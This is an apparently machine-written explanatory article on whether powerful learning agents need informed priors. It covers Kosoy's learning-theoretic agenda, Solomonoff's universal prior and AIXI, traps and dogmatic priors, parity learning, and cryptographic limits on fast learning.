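# Do powerful learning agents need highly informed priors?

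## What are an informed prior and a strong feasibility result?

A learning agent is a program that acts in an environment it does not fully know and improves with experience, such as one that masters a video game by playing it or one that works out how to make a robot walk. It has to start from assumptions about its environment, because experience alone supports no conclusions. A learner that gave equal weight to every conceivable environment would have no reason to expect the future to resemble the past, a point made precise by the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory. Theorists write the starting assumptions as a prior, the weights that a learner gives to possible environments before it has seen any data.

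How much knowledge the prior must contain determines how simple a powerful AI algorithm can be. The prior is part of the initial algorithm, which is the learning program before it has any experience. If powerful learning requires a prior containing many facts about objects, language, physics and other agents, the initial algorithm must be long, and engineers or evolution must have supplied the detail. If a few simple assumptions are enough, the initial algorithm could be short. In both cases, the trained agent may be enormous because it stores what it has learned.

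The view that simple assumptions are enough comes from the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme of the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. She first described it in 2018 and updated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). On this view, an agent with realistic computing power can learn efficiently in any environment that satisfies a few simple assumptions, and making such assumptions amounts to having an uninformed prior. A powerful agent could then develop from a short initial algorithm. In 2018 Kosoy was less confident that strong AI has a simple algorithm than that intelligence has a mathematical theory, and her main evidence was that humans solve problems very different from the ones they evolved to solve.

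Designers also have a practical reason to want agents that need little built-in knowledge. A reply in the discussion under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), an introduction to one branch of Kosoy's programme, points out that designers need learning algorithms because they lack much of the knowledge they want the agent to have, and writing down the rest would take too much labour. This does not prove that an agent can get by with little built-in knowledge.

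### Hypothesis classes

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of possible environments it considers, and each one is a hypothesis. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with coin flips. The learner assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, so its class contains one hypothesis for each probability of heads from 0 to 1, and its prior weights them equally. After s heads in n flips, Bayesian updating puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Seven heads in ten flips give 8/12, or about 0.67. If the coin does have a fixed bias, the estimate converges to it.

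If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the estimate settles at 1/2, which is the best estimate in the class, and the learner never picks up the simple pattern. It does even worse on one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of every long run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, and then the other side comes up throughout the next run. More data cannot help, because the class contains no hypothesis about runs.

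Some mismatch of this kind is unavoidable in practice. Kosoy explained in a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, that an agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be computationally simpler than the agent, while the real world is far more complex. Nearly all the theory of learning agents still assumes that the class contains the true environment. This assumption keeps the definitions simple, and for a real agent one can read "the true environment" as a description good enough to act on.

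### Two ways to measure a prior

The description length of an object, usually called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it. A string of a million bits that alternates between 0 and 1 has a tiny K, since a one-line loop prints it. A million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, because a program in one language can run in another with a fixed-length interpreter in front of it.

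A prior can also be measured by the length of its description. An informed prior has a long description because it encodes many specific facts about one world, while an uninformed prior has a short one. The difference is a matter of degree, but the dispute is over orders of magnitude, between a page of code and many millions of bits.

A prior can be short to describe and still give the true environment very little probability. Suppose a learner must discover a rule that turns 10 input bits into one output bit. There are 1,024 possible inputs, so a truth table for the rule has 1,024 entries, and there are 2^1024 possible tables. Giving every table equal weight is about as simple as a prior can be, since it amounts to flipping a fair coin for each entry. But this prior is useless for learning the rule, because exactly half of the tables that fit the data so far have a 1 at any given unseen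 input. Even after seeing 1,023 of the entries, the learner has only even odds of predicting the last one.

Suppose the true rule is a parity rule that outputs 1 when an odd number of the bits in positions 2, 5 and 9 are 1. The table compares five priors, including Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which weights each computable environment by about 2^−K.

| Prior | Its own description | Probability of the true rule |
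|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every truth table | One line | 2^−1024 |
| Universal prior | Short: the definition of one programming language | About 2^−100, if the rule takes 100 bits of code |
| Equal weight on every parity rule | One line | 2^−10 |
| All weight on the true rule | One line, plus 10 bits to mark the positions | 1 |
| All weight on some other parity rule | One line, plus 10 bits to mark the positions | 0 |

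The prior over parity rules has a short description, but it excludes nearly every possible truth table. A prior can therefore be uninformed in this sense without being flat or broad. Statisticians mean something else by an "uninformative" prior. The prior in the last row has the opposite problem. It contains specific details about the rule, but they are wrong.

An inequality connects the two quantities. Anyone who has the prior P can give each environment a codeword, with short codewords for likely environments, so that an environment e takes about log₂(1/P(e)) bits. A description of P followed by the codeword for e is then a description of e, and so

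K(e) ≤ K(P) + log₂(1/P(e)) + c,

where c is a constant. If a world contains a million bits of irreducible detail and the prior has a description of a thousand bits, the prior can give that world a probability of at most about 2^−999,000. Such a number looks hopeless, but a learner can make up the missing bits from observation, provided that its observations carry them and that it can do the necessary computation.

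### Regret

Regret is how much less reward a learner gets than it would have if it had known the environment from the start. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of an agent that types a password into a terminal, one bit at a time. The right password takes the agent to a rewarding state where it can stay, while a wrong one makes it start again. A 20-bit password has about a million possibilities, so an agent without prior knowledge makes about half a million wrong attempts on average, at 20 keystrokes each. An agent that knew the password would need only 20 keystrokes. If the rewarding state gives one unit of reward per step, the regret is roughly ten million.

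Kosoy uses the example to show that regret can be far out of proportion to description length. Adding one bit to the password adds one bit to the environment's description but doubles the regret. An informed prior that puts all its weight on the right password takes 20 extra bits to describe and removes the regret entirely, but only at that terminal.

Theorists usually count a learner as successful on a hypothesis class if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero as runs get longer, whichever environment in the class is the true one. Traps, which are actions whose harm cannot be undone, make this impossible because the learner cannot safely try them to find out what they do. Suppose one of two buttons leads permanently to a good state and the other permanently to a bad one, and the class contains both arrangements. However the learner chooses its first press, its regret is large in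 at least one arrangement, and more computing power does not change this.

### Weak and strong feasibility

A learner with low regret is of little use if it takes too long to choose its next action. Kosoy therefore distinguished two levels of computational feasibility in 2018. A weakly feasible learner runs in time polynomial in the number of hypotheses. Since there are about 2^L descriptions of length L, this time is exponential in the description length of the right hypothesis. A strongly feasible learner runs in polynomial time on the full, exponentially large class.

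Posterior sampling, a standard method in reinforcement learning, is weakly feasible. The learner keeps a weight for every hypothesis, picks one at random according to the weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then updates all the weights. This works well with a thousand hypotheses. Another of Kosoy's examples is Levin's universal search, which runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. The work doubles with each extra bit in the length of the program it has to find.

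Kosoy thought the gap between these two levels was strongly related to the gap in theorists' understanding of deep learning. Theorists know that neural networks can express a very wide range of functions, and they know roughly how much data it takes to determine one. But finding the exact network that fits the data is NP-complete in the general case, so a fast method for it would also solve many other problems believed to have no fast solution. Engineers nevertheless train large networks that work, so practical problems must have some structure that makes training feasible, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what it is. Kosoy proposed to leave strong feasibility until last and meanwhile look for methods that would be fast given some success comparable to deep learning.

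A strong feasibility result is a proof that some strongly feasible algorithm has low regret under stated assumptions. An assumption is a property that environments may or may not have. On AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an environment that produces an endless sequence of bits, with the assumption that every even-numbered bit is zero while the odd-numbered bits can be anything.

The strong feasibility results that Kosoy knew of in 2018 covered only narrow cases, such as environments with few states. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the prior that a more ambitious result would need, which it calls a "frugal universal prior". Such a prior would favour hypotheses with short descriptions and be rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world. A learner could find a good course of action for each hypothesis in polynomial time and, traps aside, could learn which hypothesis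 is right in polynomial time with low regret. Kosoy has no such prior to offer, but she finds it plausible that deep learning algorithms already learn as if they had one.

### A worked example: parity on 100 bits

Learning parity rules is a small but complete example of a strong feasibility result. Suppose each input is 100 bits long, and the output is 1 when an odd number of the bits in a hidden set of positions are 1. The learner sees random inputs with their correct outputs. Its prior gives equal weight to every possible set of positions, so it can be described in one line, although the class contains 2^100 rules, or about 10^30.

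The difficulty is computation, not data. A wrong candidate agrees with the true rule on half of all inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 110 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate is left is below one in a thousand. But a weakly feasible learner that tests candidates one at a time, at a billion per second, would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

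Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, avoids the search. Write s₁ = 1 if position 1 belongs to the secret set and s₁ = 0 if it does not, and likewise for the other positions. Every example is then a linear equation in the unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three positions instead of 100, suppose that the input 110 gives output 1, that 011 gives 1 and that 111 gives 0:

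- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. The secret set therefore consists of positions 1 and 3, and the learner has found it without testing any candidate sets.

For 100 positions, the learner needs 100 independent equations, which it gets from fewer than 102 random examples on average. Solving them by elimination means clearing 100 unknowns from about 100 equations of about 100 terms each. That takes about a million elementary operations, which a laptop does in well under a second. Doubling the number of positions to 200 multiplies this work by eight, while the number of candidates grows by a factor of about 10^30.

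The regret is low as well. Suppose the learner has to predict each output before seeing it. Whenever the new input is a sum of earlier inputs, the learner can add up the earlier outputs and predict with certainty. Otherwise it guesses, and the true output gives it a new independent equation. That can happen at most 100 times, so the learner makes at most 100 mistakes however long the sequence runs, while a learner that knew the rule from the start would make none.

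Nothing in this algorithm encodes which positions matter. It is fast because parity rules are linear, one general fact about the class that a programmer can state in a line. The result depends just as heavily on the outputs always being correct. If random errors corrupt even a small fixed fraction of them, elimination fails, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works instead.

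## Would a learner with unlimited computing power need an informed prior?

Gaussian elimination fails on the parity problem when some outputs are randomly wrong, but a learner with unlimited computing power could still find the rule. If a tenth of the outputs were wrong, it could check all 2^100 candidate rules against a few hundred examples and keep the one that fits best. Theorists study such learners to identify what prior knowledge computation cannot replace.

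### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert published the best-known no-free-lunch theorem for learning from examples in 1996. He proved that all learners have the same average error on inputs they have not yet seen, if the average gives every possible rule equal weight. This includes a learner that finds a pattern and then predicts the opposite. The truth tables with 10 input bits illustrate why. The tables that fit the data are evenly split on every unseen input, so any prediction is right in exactly half of them.

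This result depends on weighting all tables equally. There are 2^1024 tables, and fewer than 2^101 have a description of 100 bits or less. These simple tables make up less than one part in 2^923 of the average, so a learner could get all of them right with almost no effect on its score. Nearly all the weight is on tables with no pattern. The theorem proves that a learner cannot beat chance unless it treats some rules as more likely than others. It does not establish how much the learner must assume, or that the assumption must be specific to the problem.

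Equal weighting is not neutral either, because it depends on how the possibilities are listed. Legg's doctoral thesis on idealised agents, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), gives the example of a coin that may be biased towards heads, biased towards tails, or fair. Equal weights give the fair coin a probability of 1/3, or 1/2 if the possibilities are listed as just "biased" and "fair".

Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that real problems produce simple data far more often than the theorems' uniform average does, and that neural networks are also biased towards simplicity. They were replying to the many researchers who have taken the theorems to mean that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. In their experiments, networks designed for images could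 compress data from unrelated fields, and untrained language models with random weights favoured simple sequences. On this view, a general preference for simplicity is enough to avoid the theorems' limits on real data. This is an empirical claim about the data people actually collect, and the preference is still an assumption, though it can be stated in one sentence.

### Solomonoff's bound for prediction

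Solomonoff's universal prior makes the preference for simplicity exact. Suppose a learner has to predict a sequence of bits, one at a time. The universal prior M gives a string x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x),

where the sum runs over all computable probability distributions ν on sequences. (Strictly, it runs over a somewhat larger class, and M itself is not computable.) Solomonoff's original definition was the chance that a computer running a random program prints something that begins with x. Legg explains that the two versions differ by at most a constant factor.

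Now let P be any computable prior over sequences. P is one of the distributions in the sum and no term is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as P's own term:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(P)) P(x).

This property, called dominance, limits how much worse M can predict than P. The usual measure of bad prediction is log loss. A learner that gave probability q to the bit that then appears loses log₂(1/q) bits, which is 1 bit for q = 0.5, about 0.15 for q = 0.9 and about 3.3 for q = 0.1. Since the probabilities of successive bits multiply, their losses add up, and the total loss on x is log₂(1/M(x)). Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

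log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + K(P).

Starting with M instead of P therefore adds at most K(P) bits of loss on any string, however long.

When the sequence follows a fixed rule, the same inequality limits the number of wrong guesses. Each time the learner guesses wrongly, it gives the true bit a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability it assigns to the true sequence at least halves. That probability can never fall below 2^(−K), where K is the description length of the rule, so the learner makes at most K wrong guesses in total. Solomonoff proved a similar result for random sequences in 1978. If μ is the true distribution and K(μ) is its description length, the expected squared errors in the learner's probabilities add up to at most 0.35 K(μ) over all time. If K(μ) is 10,000 bits, the expected number of times the learner's probability is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 350,000,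 even if the sequence never ends.

These bounds require unlimited computing power. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that for any computable predictor, one can define a sequence whose next bit is always the one the predictor considers less likely. The predictor is wrong at every step, even though the program for the sequence is barely longer than the predictor's own. M avoids this problem only because it is not computable, so no program can produce the corresponding sequence for M.

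### What a 10,000-bit head start is worth

The prior P in the inequality can be that of a better-informed rival, even if it isn't the true one. The bound then limits how much advantage the rival's knowledge gives it over the learner.

Two hypothetical learners read the same English text. The first loses one bit per character, using an informed prior that encodes facts about English and takes 10,000 bits to describe. The second starts from M.

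| Characters read | Loss with the informed prior | Loss with M, at most | Extra loss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (about a page) | 2,000 bits | 12,000 bits | 500% |
| 1 million (two or three novels) | 1,000,000 bits | 1,010,000 bits | 1% |
| 1 billion | 1,000,000,000 bits | 1,000,010,000 bits | 0.001% |

The informed prior can save at most 10,000 bits compared with M. If some of its facts are wrong, it may do worse than M, with no limit on how much worse. The bound for M holds against every computable prior, so M can do only a limited amount worse than a computable prior whose facts are right.

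A head start of this size matters when data are scarce. Someone who must predict 50 yes-or-no outcomes loses only 50 bits by giving even odds every time, so a guarantee of at most 10,000 extra bits is worthless, and an informed prior might help a great deal. The choice of programming language can create the same problem. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a language in which every program is longer than some number m. Every K is then larger than m, and the bound on mistakes does not limit errors in the first m predictions. The language changes K only by a constant, but Leike notes that the constant can be so large that no guarantee for a fixed period holds in all languages.

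A predictor with unlimited computing power can do without an informed prior if it uses an ordinary programming language and has plenty of data. Its initial ignorance adds a fixed number of bits to its total prediction error, however much data it sees.

### Why acting is different

A predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, so it finds out about every mistake, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. The standard model of an agent with unlimited computing power is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI has a universal prior over all computable environments. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected total reward, giving less weight to distant rewards than to near ones. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI's forecasts of its own rewards converge to the truth, but its beliefs about the actions it never takes may stay wrong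 forever.

Learning is even harder when environments contain traps. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls a class of environments learnable if some way of acting brings the average regret towards zero in all of them. The earlier example of two buttons with permanent effects shows how a class can fail to be learnable. In environment X, button A leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step, and button B leads to Hell, where it is always 0. In environment Y, the buttons are swapped. An agent that presses A with probability p has an expected regret of 1 − p in X and p in Y. These add up to 1, so the regret is at least 1/2 in one of the two environments, however long the future is.

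Environments X and Y each take only a few lines of code. The class of all computable environments contains them both, so no agent can learn that class. X and Y differ by a single bit. For a predictor with a universal prior, a missing bit adds about one bit of log loss, but an agent that lacks this bit stands to lose, on average over the two environments, half of what it could have gained.

The prospects for learning are much better without traps. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the rule of thumb that a class of environments is learnable if no mistake made in a short time loses too much reward in any of them. A row of slot machines with fixed odds meets this condition, since a bad pull loses only one coin. Leike proved a more general result for posterior sampling, in which the agent acts for a while on one randomly chosen hypothesis. The agent's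 average regret tends to zero in any environment that lets it recover from its mistakes, so it can start with an uninformed prior.

### Badly chosen universal priors

AIXI can fail even in a harmless world if its universal prior is bad. Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing a "dogmatic prior". They start with an ordinary universal prior and any computable policy, however foolish, such as always pulling the leftmost lever. They then define an environment that behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the old weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new prior is also universal.

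An agent with this prior may never find out that the threat is empty. While it follows the policy, the threatening environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01. The agent values any departure at no more than 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, because it is almost certain Hell would follow. If it expects an average reward of 0.02 from the leftmost lever, it keeps pulling that lever, even if the next one gives a reward of 1 every time. It departs from the policy only if the reward it expects from following it falls to about ε.

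A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than guessing. If the task is to predict bits for a reward of 1 per correct bit, the prior can hold AIXI to a policy that is right a third of the time, while coin flips would be right half the time. Leike and Hutter also used a well-known measure of machine intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments with universal weights. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI's score on this measure can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value.

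The same change of prior would hardly matter for a predictor. The new prior gives every string at least ε/2 times its old probability, so for ε = 0.01 it adds less than eight bits of log loss over a lifetime. The dogmatic prior also has a short description whenever the policy is simple, so it still counts as uninformed. It contains very little about the world beyond one false belief, but that belief stops the agent from testing whether the belief is true.

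One exception is an agent that cares only about the next reward. It succeeds at predicting sequences because the prospect of later punishment does not affect its choices. Dogmatic priors also do no lasting harm in certain environments where every state remains reachable, provided the agent plans further and further ahead.

All this is a worst case. Leike and Hutter regard the languages behind such priors as unnatural, and a designer is unlikely to pick one by accident. But nobody has a definition of a natural language that would exclude them. One could require that the language be easy to translate to and from a reference language, but someone would still have to choose the reference language.

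Adding deliberate exploration to AIXI helps correct false fears, but it doesn't protect the agent from real dangers. An agent that tries the other levers discovers that nothing terrible happens. However, Leike and Hutter point out two drawbacks. The agent has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In return, exploration guarantees that the agent's choices eventually become about as good as possible given the situation it is then in, but an agent can meet that guarantee by walking into a trap, where no choice makes any difference.

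### How humanity avoided traps

The real world has traps, death being the most obvious, yet humanity has learned a great deal without destroying itself. Kosoy discussed this puzzle in 2018. A child can explore freely because its parents keep it out of danger, and the parents learned about the dangers from earlier generations. DNA carries even older knowledge, acquired through evolution. But this inheritance must begin somewhere, and Kosoy asked how humanity as a whole, regarded as a single agent, managed without a parent.

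Her tentative answer was that humanity lives in a favourable environment and, on some level, knows it. One person or a small group can hardly lead the whole species into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely agree to try the same unusual thing at once. Human history then resembles a learning process in which each life is one episode, so a fatal mistake ends only that episode. Kosoy also pointed out that evolution has produced new gene sequences for billions of years, and none has wiped out all life. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if one had, nobody would be here to record it. She added that the hypothesis gives little comfort about the risks from AI.

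A commenter objected that people avoid some traps by reasoning rather than by trial and error. Nobody had to fight a nuclear war to learn that it would be a disaster, and the world restricted CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, because of scientific knowledge that no one is born with. The commenter also thought that the survival of life on Earth was too low a standard. Most species have died out, and a disaster that killed all humans, or 99% of them, would be unacceptable even if the survivors could rebuild or other intelligent life could evolve.

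Kosoy answered that by "learning" she meant only doing well in an environment that is unknown at first, which allows for thinking. An agent that already believes an action is harmful need not try it. She thought CFCs were a poor counterexample, because no small group could have destroyed humanity with them and governments acted only when some of the damage was already visible. She also suggested that the world may come in layers, where safe exploration of one layer teaches an agent enough to avoid the traps in the next. The commenter doubted that our world is like this. Kosoy conceded that it was unclear whether this condition amounted to more than the prior being learnable, which was what needed explaining.

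They also disagreed about what to conclude from the two buttons. Kosoy wanted an assumption that would exclude such pairs of environments, so that one could prove an agent effective in every environment that remains. The commenter preferred to keep both environments and give up the guarantee, and suggested giving the agent a good fixed prior and having it maximise expected reward, as AIXI does. Kosoy replied that agents with simple priors often fail through "Bayesian paranoia", as she called it. For example, the hypothesis that raising one's left arm leads to Hell is quite simple, and an agent that takes it seriously never raises the arm, so it never finds out that the hypothesis is false. She argued that if an agent with a simple prior did well in our world, its success would look like a coincidence.

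The commenter denied that it would be one, arguing that evolution tries many priors and keeps those that work, and that there are plenty of simple ones to try. Their views ended up fairly close. Kosoy expected evolution to produce a prior that roughly summarizes physics, short enough for evolution to find and accurate enough to give the real world a high probability. The commenter agreed that the existence of a simple prior that works in our universe still needs an explanation, but would not accept a general assumption that things turn out well. The commenter wanted specific reasons from physics, such as that most effects stay local and die away.

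Inherited knowledge and selection by evolution both depend on a favourable environment of the kind Kosoy described. Somebody had to eat the poisonous mushroom before parents could warn their children about it, and a lineage that feared heights outlived its rivals only because some of the rivals fell. In each case, the trap caught only some individuals, and what happened to them provided information for the group. Neither process can provide direct information about a trap that catches the whole group at once. People can foresee such a trap only by reasoning from what they have learned safely elsewhere, as they did with nuclear war.

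### Knowledge that data cannot replace

Data can replace prior knowledge of anything a learner can discover before it needs to know it. With unlimited computing power, this includes the grammar of a language, the laws of physics, the layout of a city and the habits of other agents, as long as the learner sees enough of them and can recover from its early mistakes. But the learner needs prior knowledge of which actions are irreversible and harmful when no safe observation gives any warning, because it could otherwise find out only by taking them.

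Such knowledge need not be in the prior if a teacher can pass it on. Kosoy designed delegative reinforcement learning for this purpose. The agent hands control to a human adviser when it is unsure whether an action is safe, and learns from what the adviser does. The designers still have to build in the assumption that the adviser avoids traps. A commenter objected that an adviser may no longer be a safe guide once the agent is carrying out plans the adviser does not understand, such as building a nuclear reactor.

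Without a teacher, an agent needs a longer prior the more independent traps it faces. Suppose it has to pass 20 unmarked pairs of Heaven and Hell buttons in a row, each arranged independently. An agent that knows nothing about the arrangement has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through, while an agent with 20 extra bits in its prior gets through every time. If every bad button is red, one short rule is enough for 20 pairs or for 20 million. An agent with unlimited computing power can therefore need very little prior knowledge even in an enormously detailed world, provided that the world's dangers follow a few simple rules or give some warning.

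## Why can a fast algorithm not learn everything that is simple to describe?

With unlimited computing power, a learner can test every short hypothesis against its data. A fast learner needs a shortcut to find the right one, and a small change to the problem can remove it. For example, Gaussian elimination can solve the parity problem on 100 bits when the data has no errors, but it fails when a tenth of the outputs are randomly wrong, even though the rules are as short as before.

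### Parity with wrong outputs

Elimination adds equations together, which compounds their errors. A sum of equations is correct only if an even number of them are wrong. If 10% of the equations are wrong, a sum of two is correct 82% of the time, a sum of ten about 55% of the time, and a sum of twenty 50.6% of the time. Solving for 100 unknowns combines dozens of equations, so the results are correct only slightly more than half the time.

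The learner could instead pick 100 equations at random and hope they are all correct. The chance of this is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. The learner can check each solution against further examples and repeat until one passes, which takes a laptop a minute or so. With 200 positions the chance falls to one in 1.4 billion, and with 1,000 positions to below one in 10^45.

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* describes a better method, but its running time is only slightly less than exponential. The method takes polynomial time if the learner knows that the rule uses only about the first log n × log log n positions of an n-bit input. Testing every candidate takes polynomial time for only about log n positions. For inputs of a million bits, the limits are about 86 positions for the better method and 20 for testing every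 candidate, up to constant factors.

The hidden set is hard to find because a learner that improves its guess step by step gets no sign that it is getting closer. The right set agrees with 90% of the outputs, but a set with nine of its ten positions right agrees with only about half of them, as does a set chosen at random.

A method that works for randomly chosen hidden sets can be made to work for all of them, so the difficulty doesn't come from a few awkward sets. Given examples from any hidden set, the learner can choose a random set of its own, compute its parity on each input and add the result to the given output. The altered examples follow the parity rule of a new set, made up of the positions that belong to exactly one of the two sets. This new set is completely random, so the method finds it, and the learner then cancels out its own set to recover the original.

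### A rule with a secret key

Noisy parity is a candidate one-way function, meaning a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. A computer can quickly produce the noisy examples from a hidden set, a list of inputs and a list of errors. Inverting the function would mean recovering the hidden set from those examples. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but most modern cryptography depends on them.

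Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and an input and returns a bit. Someone who lacks the key and has limited computing time cannot distinguish the outputs from coin flips, even if they choose the inputs.

Such a function gives an environment that is simple to describe, fast to run and unpredictable. The environment uses a random 128-bit key, and at step n it computes the function on the number n. The agent guesses each output bit before seeing it and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. The program for this environment might take 3,000 bits, including the key, and a laptop can compute each output in about a microsecond.

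A learner with unlimited computing power soon masters this environment, because 150 outputs are almost certainly enough to identify the key. But testing all 2^128 keys at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years.

If the function is secure, no fast learner can find a shortcut for predicting its outputs. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) sets out the proof, which shows how a successful learner could be used to break the function's security. A fast learner would count as successful if, after seeing a million outputs, it guessed 51% of later ones correctly.

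1. A codebreaker has a box that contains either the function with a secret key or a device that flips a fair coin for each new input. The task is to find out which.
2. The codebreaker enters 1, 2, 3 and so on, and shows the box's first million answers to the learner.
3. The learner then guesses each of the next 100,000 answers before seeing it. If the box flips coins, nothing the learner has seen helps, and it gets about 50,000 right.
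4. If the box contains the function, the learner gets about 51,000 right. Chance rarely moves the count by more than 500, so the codebreaker can tell which box it is. The function is therefore not secure.

Leslie Valiant noticed this conflict in 1984, in the paper that introduced the standard model of learning from examples. Goldberg and colleagues show that it arises even if a learner only has to do slightly better than chance on typical rules. If one-way functions exist, every fast learner fails to do this for at least one family of rules that small circuits can compute.

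Here the data determine the key after about 150 steps and the agent lacks only computing time, whereas in the password example it lacked data, because a wrong attempt revealed almost nothing. The agent's regret grows by about half a unit per step for as long as anyone could run it. Excluding slow hypotheses from the prior does not help, because the true hypothesis is fast to compute. As with the password, building the key into the prior helps only with that key, and a prior that listed a billion keys would still omit almost all the others.

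Even a single fixed sequence can limit how well every fast strategy can do. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) considers gamblers who bet on the bits of a sequence at even odds. If one-way functions exist, there are sequences that fast programs can generate from descriptions a tenth as long as the output. A gambler who could fully exploit this regularity would multiply the starting money by about 2^900 over 1,000 bits. In the long run, polynomial-time gamblers multiply their money by at most about 2^500 per 1,000 bits.

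### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

Small neural networks can compute anything that small circuits can, so no fast algorithm can learn every small network if one-way functions exist. Earlier hardness results for networks proved less. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in the late 1980s that exact training is NP-complete even for a network of three threshold units, two of which feed into the third. Their theorem covers only worst-case sets of examples and learners that must find weights for exactly this network, so it does not rule out fast training on typical data or with a larger network.

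Hardness results based on cryptography hold whatever kind of predictor the learner uses, and some apply to typical instances. In 2020, Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi proved that most networks with one hidden layer and randomly drawn weights are hard to learn if the inputs may come from any distribution. In 2021, they proved that shallow networks are hard to learn when the inputs follow the standard normal distribution but the weights may be specially chosen. Both proofs rely on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard on average.

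*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that the difficulty arises even in a very simple architecture. A single threshold unit reads a string of bits, appends its output to the string, and repeats. Over enough steps, it can carry out any polynomial-time computation. If one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can learn such units in general from only the inputs and final answers.

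Learning to act has a similar gap between what the data determine and what a fast learner can find. In 2022, Daniel Kane and co-authors studied environments where the value of each state, and of each action in it, is a weighted sum of a few known features. Learners need only a modest number of observations in such environments, however many states there are. But Kane and co-authors proved that no fast algorithm can learn to act well in all of them unless NP = RP, which nearly all theorists think is false. Their proof turns a logical formula into an environment where an agent can succeed only by solving the formula. This is a worst-case result, since it assumes only that some formulas are hard to solve.

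All of this is consistent with the success of neural networks in practice. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the learning algorithms people use are not guaranteed to learn all small circuits, and that nobody has used them to break standard cryptography.

### Universal prediction and cryptography

Solomonoff's universal prior is not computable, but a natural substitute drops every program that takes more than, say, a million steps per bit. This time-bounded prior still includes the environment with the secret key and gives it a weight of about 2^−3000. By the argument for Solomonoff's bound, a learner that predicted with this prior would make at most about 3,000 mistakes in that environment. No fast learner can make so few if the function is secure. So if one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can compute the time-bounded prior's predictions, or even approximate them well.

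The converse is harder to prove. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin outlined the connection in 1990. Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima turned their ideas into a full prediction algorithm in 2023 and obtained a stronger guarantee in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025). In the table, a program's output may depend on coin flips, and predicting it means giving nearly the right probabilities for what comes next.

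| Result | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990 | One-way functions do not exist | For any given fast program, a fast algorithm can predict how its typical outputs continue. The reverse implication also holds. |
| Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023 | One-way functions do not exist | A fast algorithm can predict the outputs of most fast programs without knowing which one is running. |
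| Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025 | A fast algorithm can approximate the time-bounded description length of every string | A fast algorithm can predict the outputs of every short, fast program without knowing which one is running. |

The time-bounded description length of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass, shows that one-way functions exist exactly when this length is hard to compute for typical strings.

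Fast learning under a time-bounded universal prior is therefore possible only if one-way functions do not exist. If they do not exist, fast learning is possible on average, for most programs drawn from the prior. Hirahara and Nanashima need the stronger assumption in the last row to cover every program. That assumption would hold if all NP problems were easy on typical inputs.

The earlier algorithm's running time grew exponentially with the depth of the history. Depth is how many bits shorter the history's description could be if programs were allowed to run much longer, and a program of s bits can produce a history about s bits deep. The 2025 algorithm divides the history into blocks. Candidate programs have to account only for the current block and can consult all the earlier ones. Since the whole history is at most about s bits deep, each block adds only a little depth on average given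 the earlier blocks, so the running time becomes polynomial.

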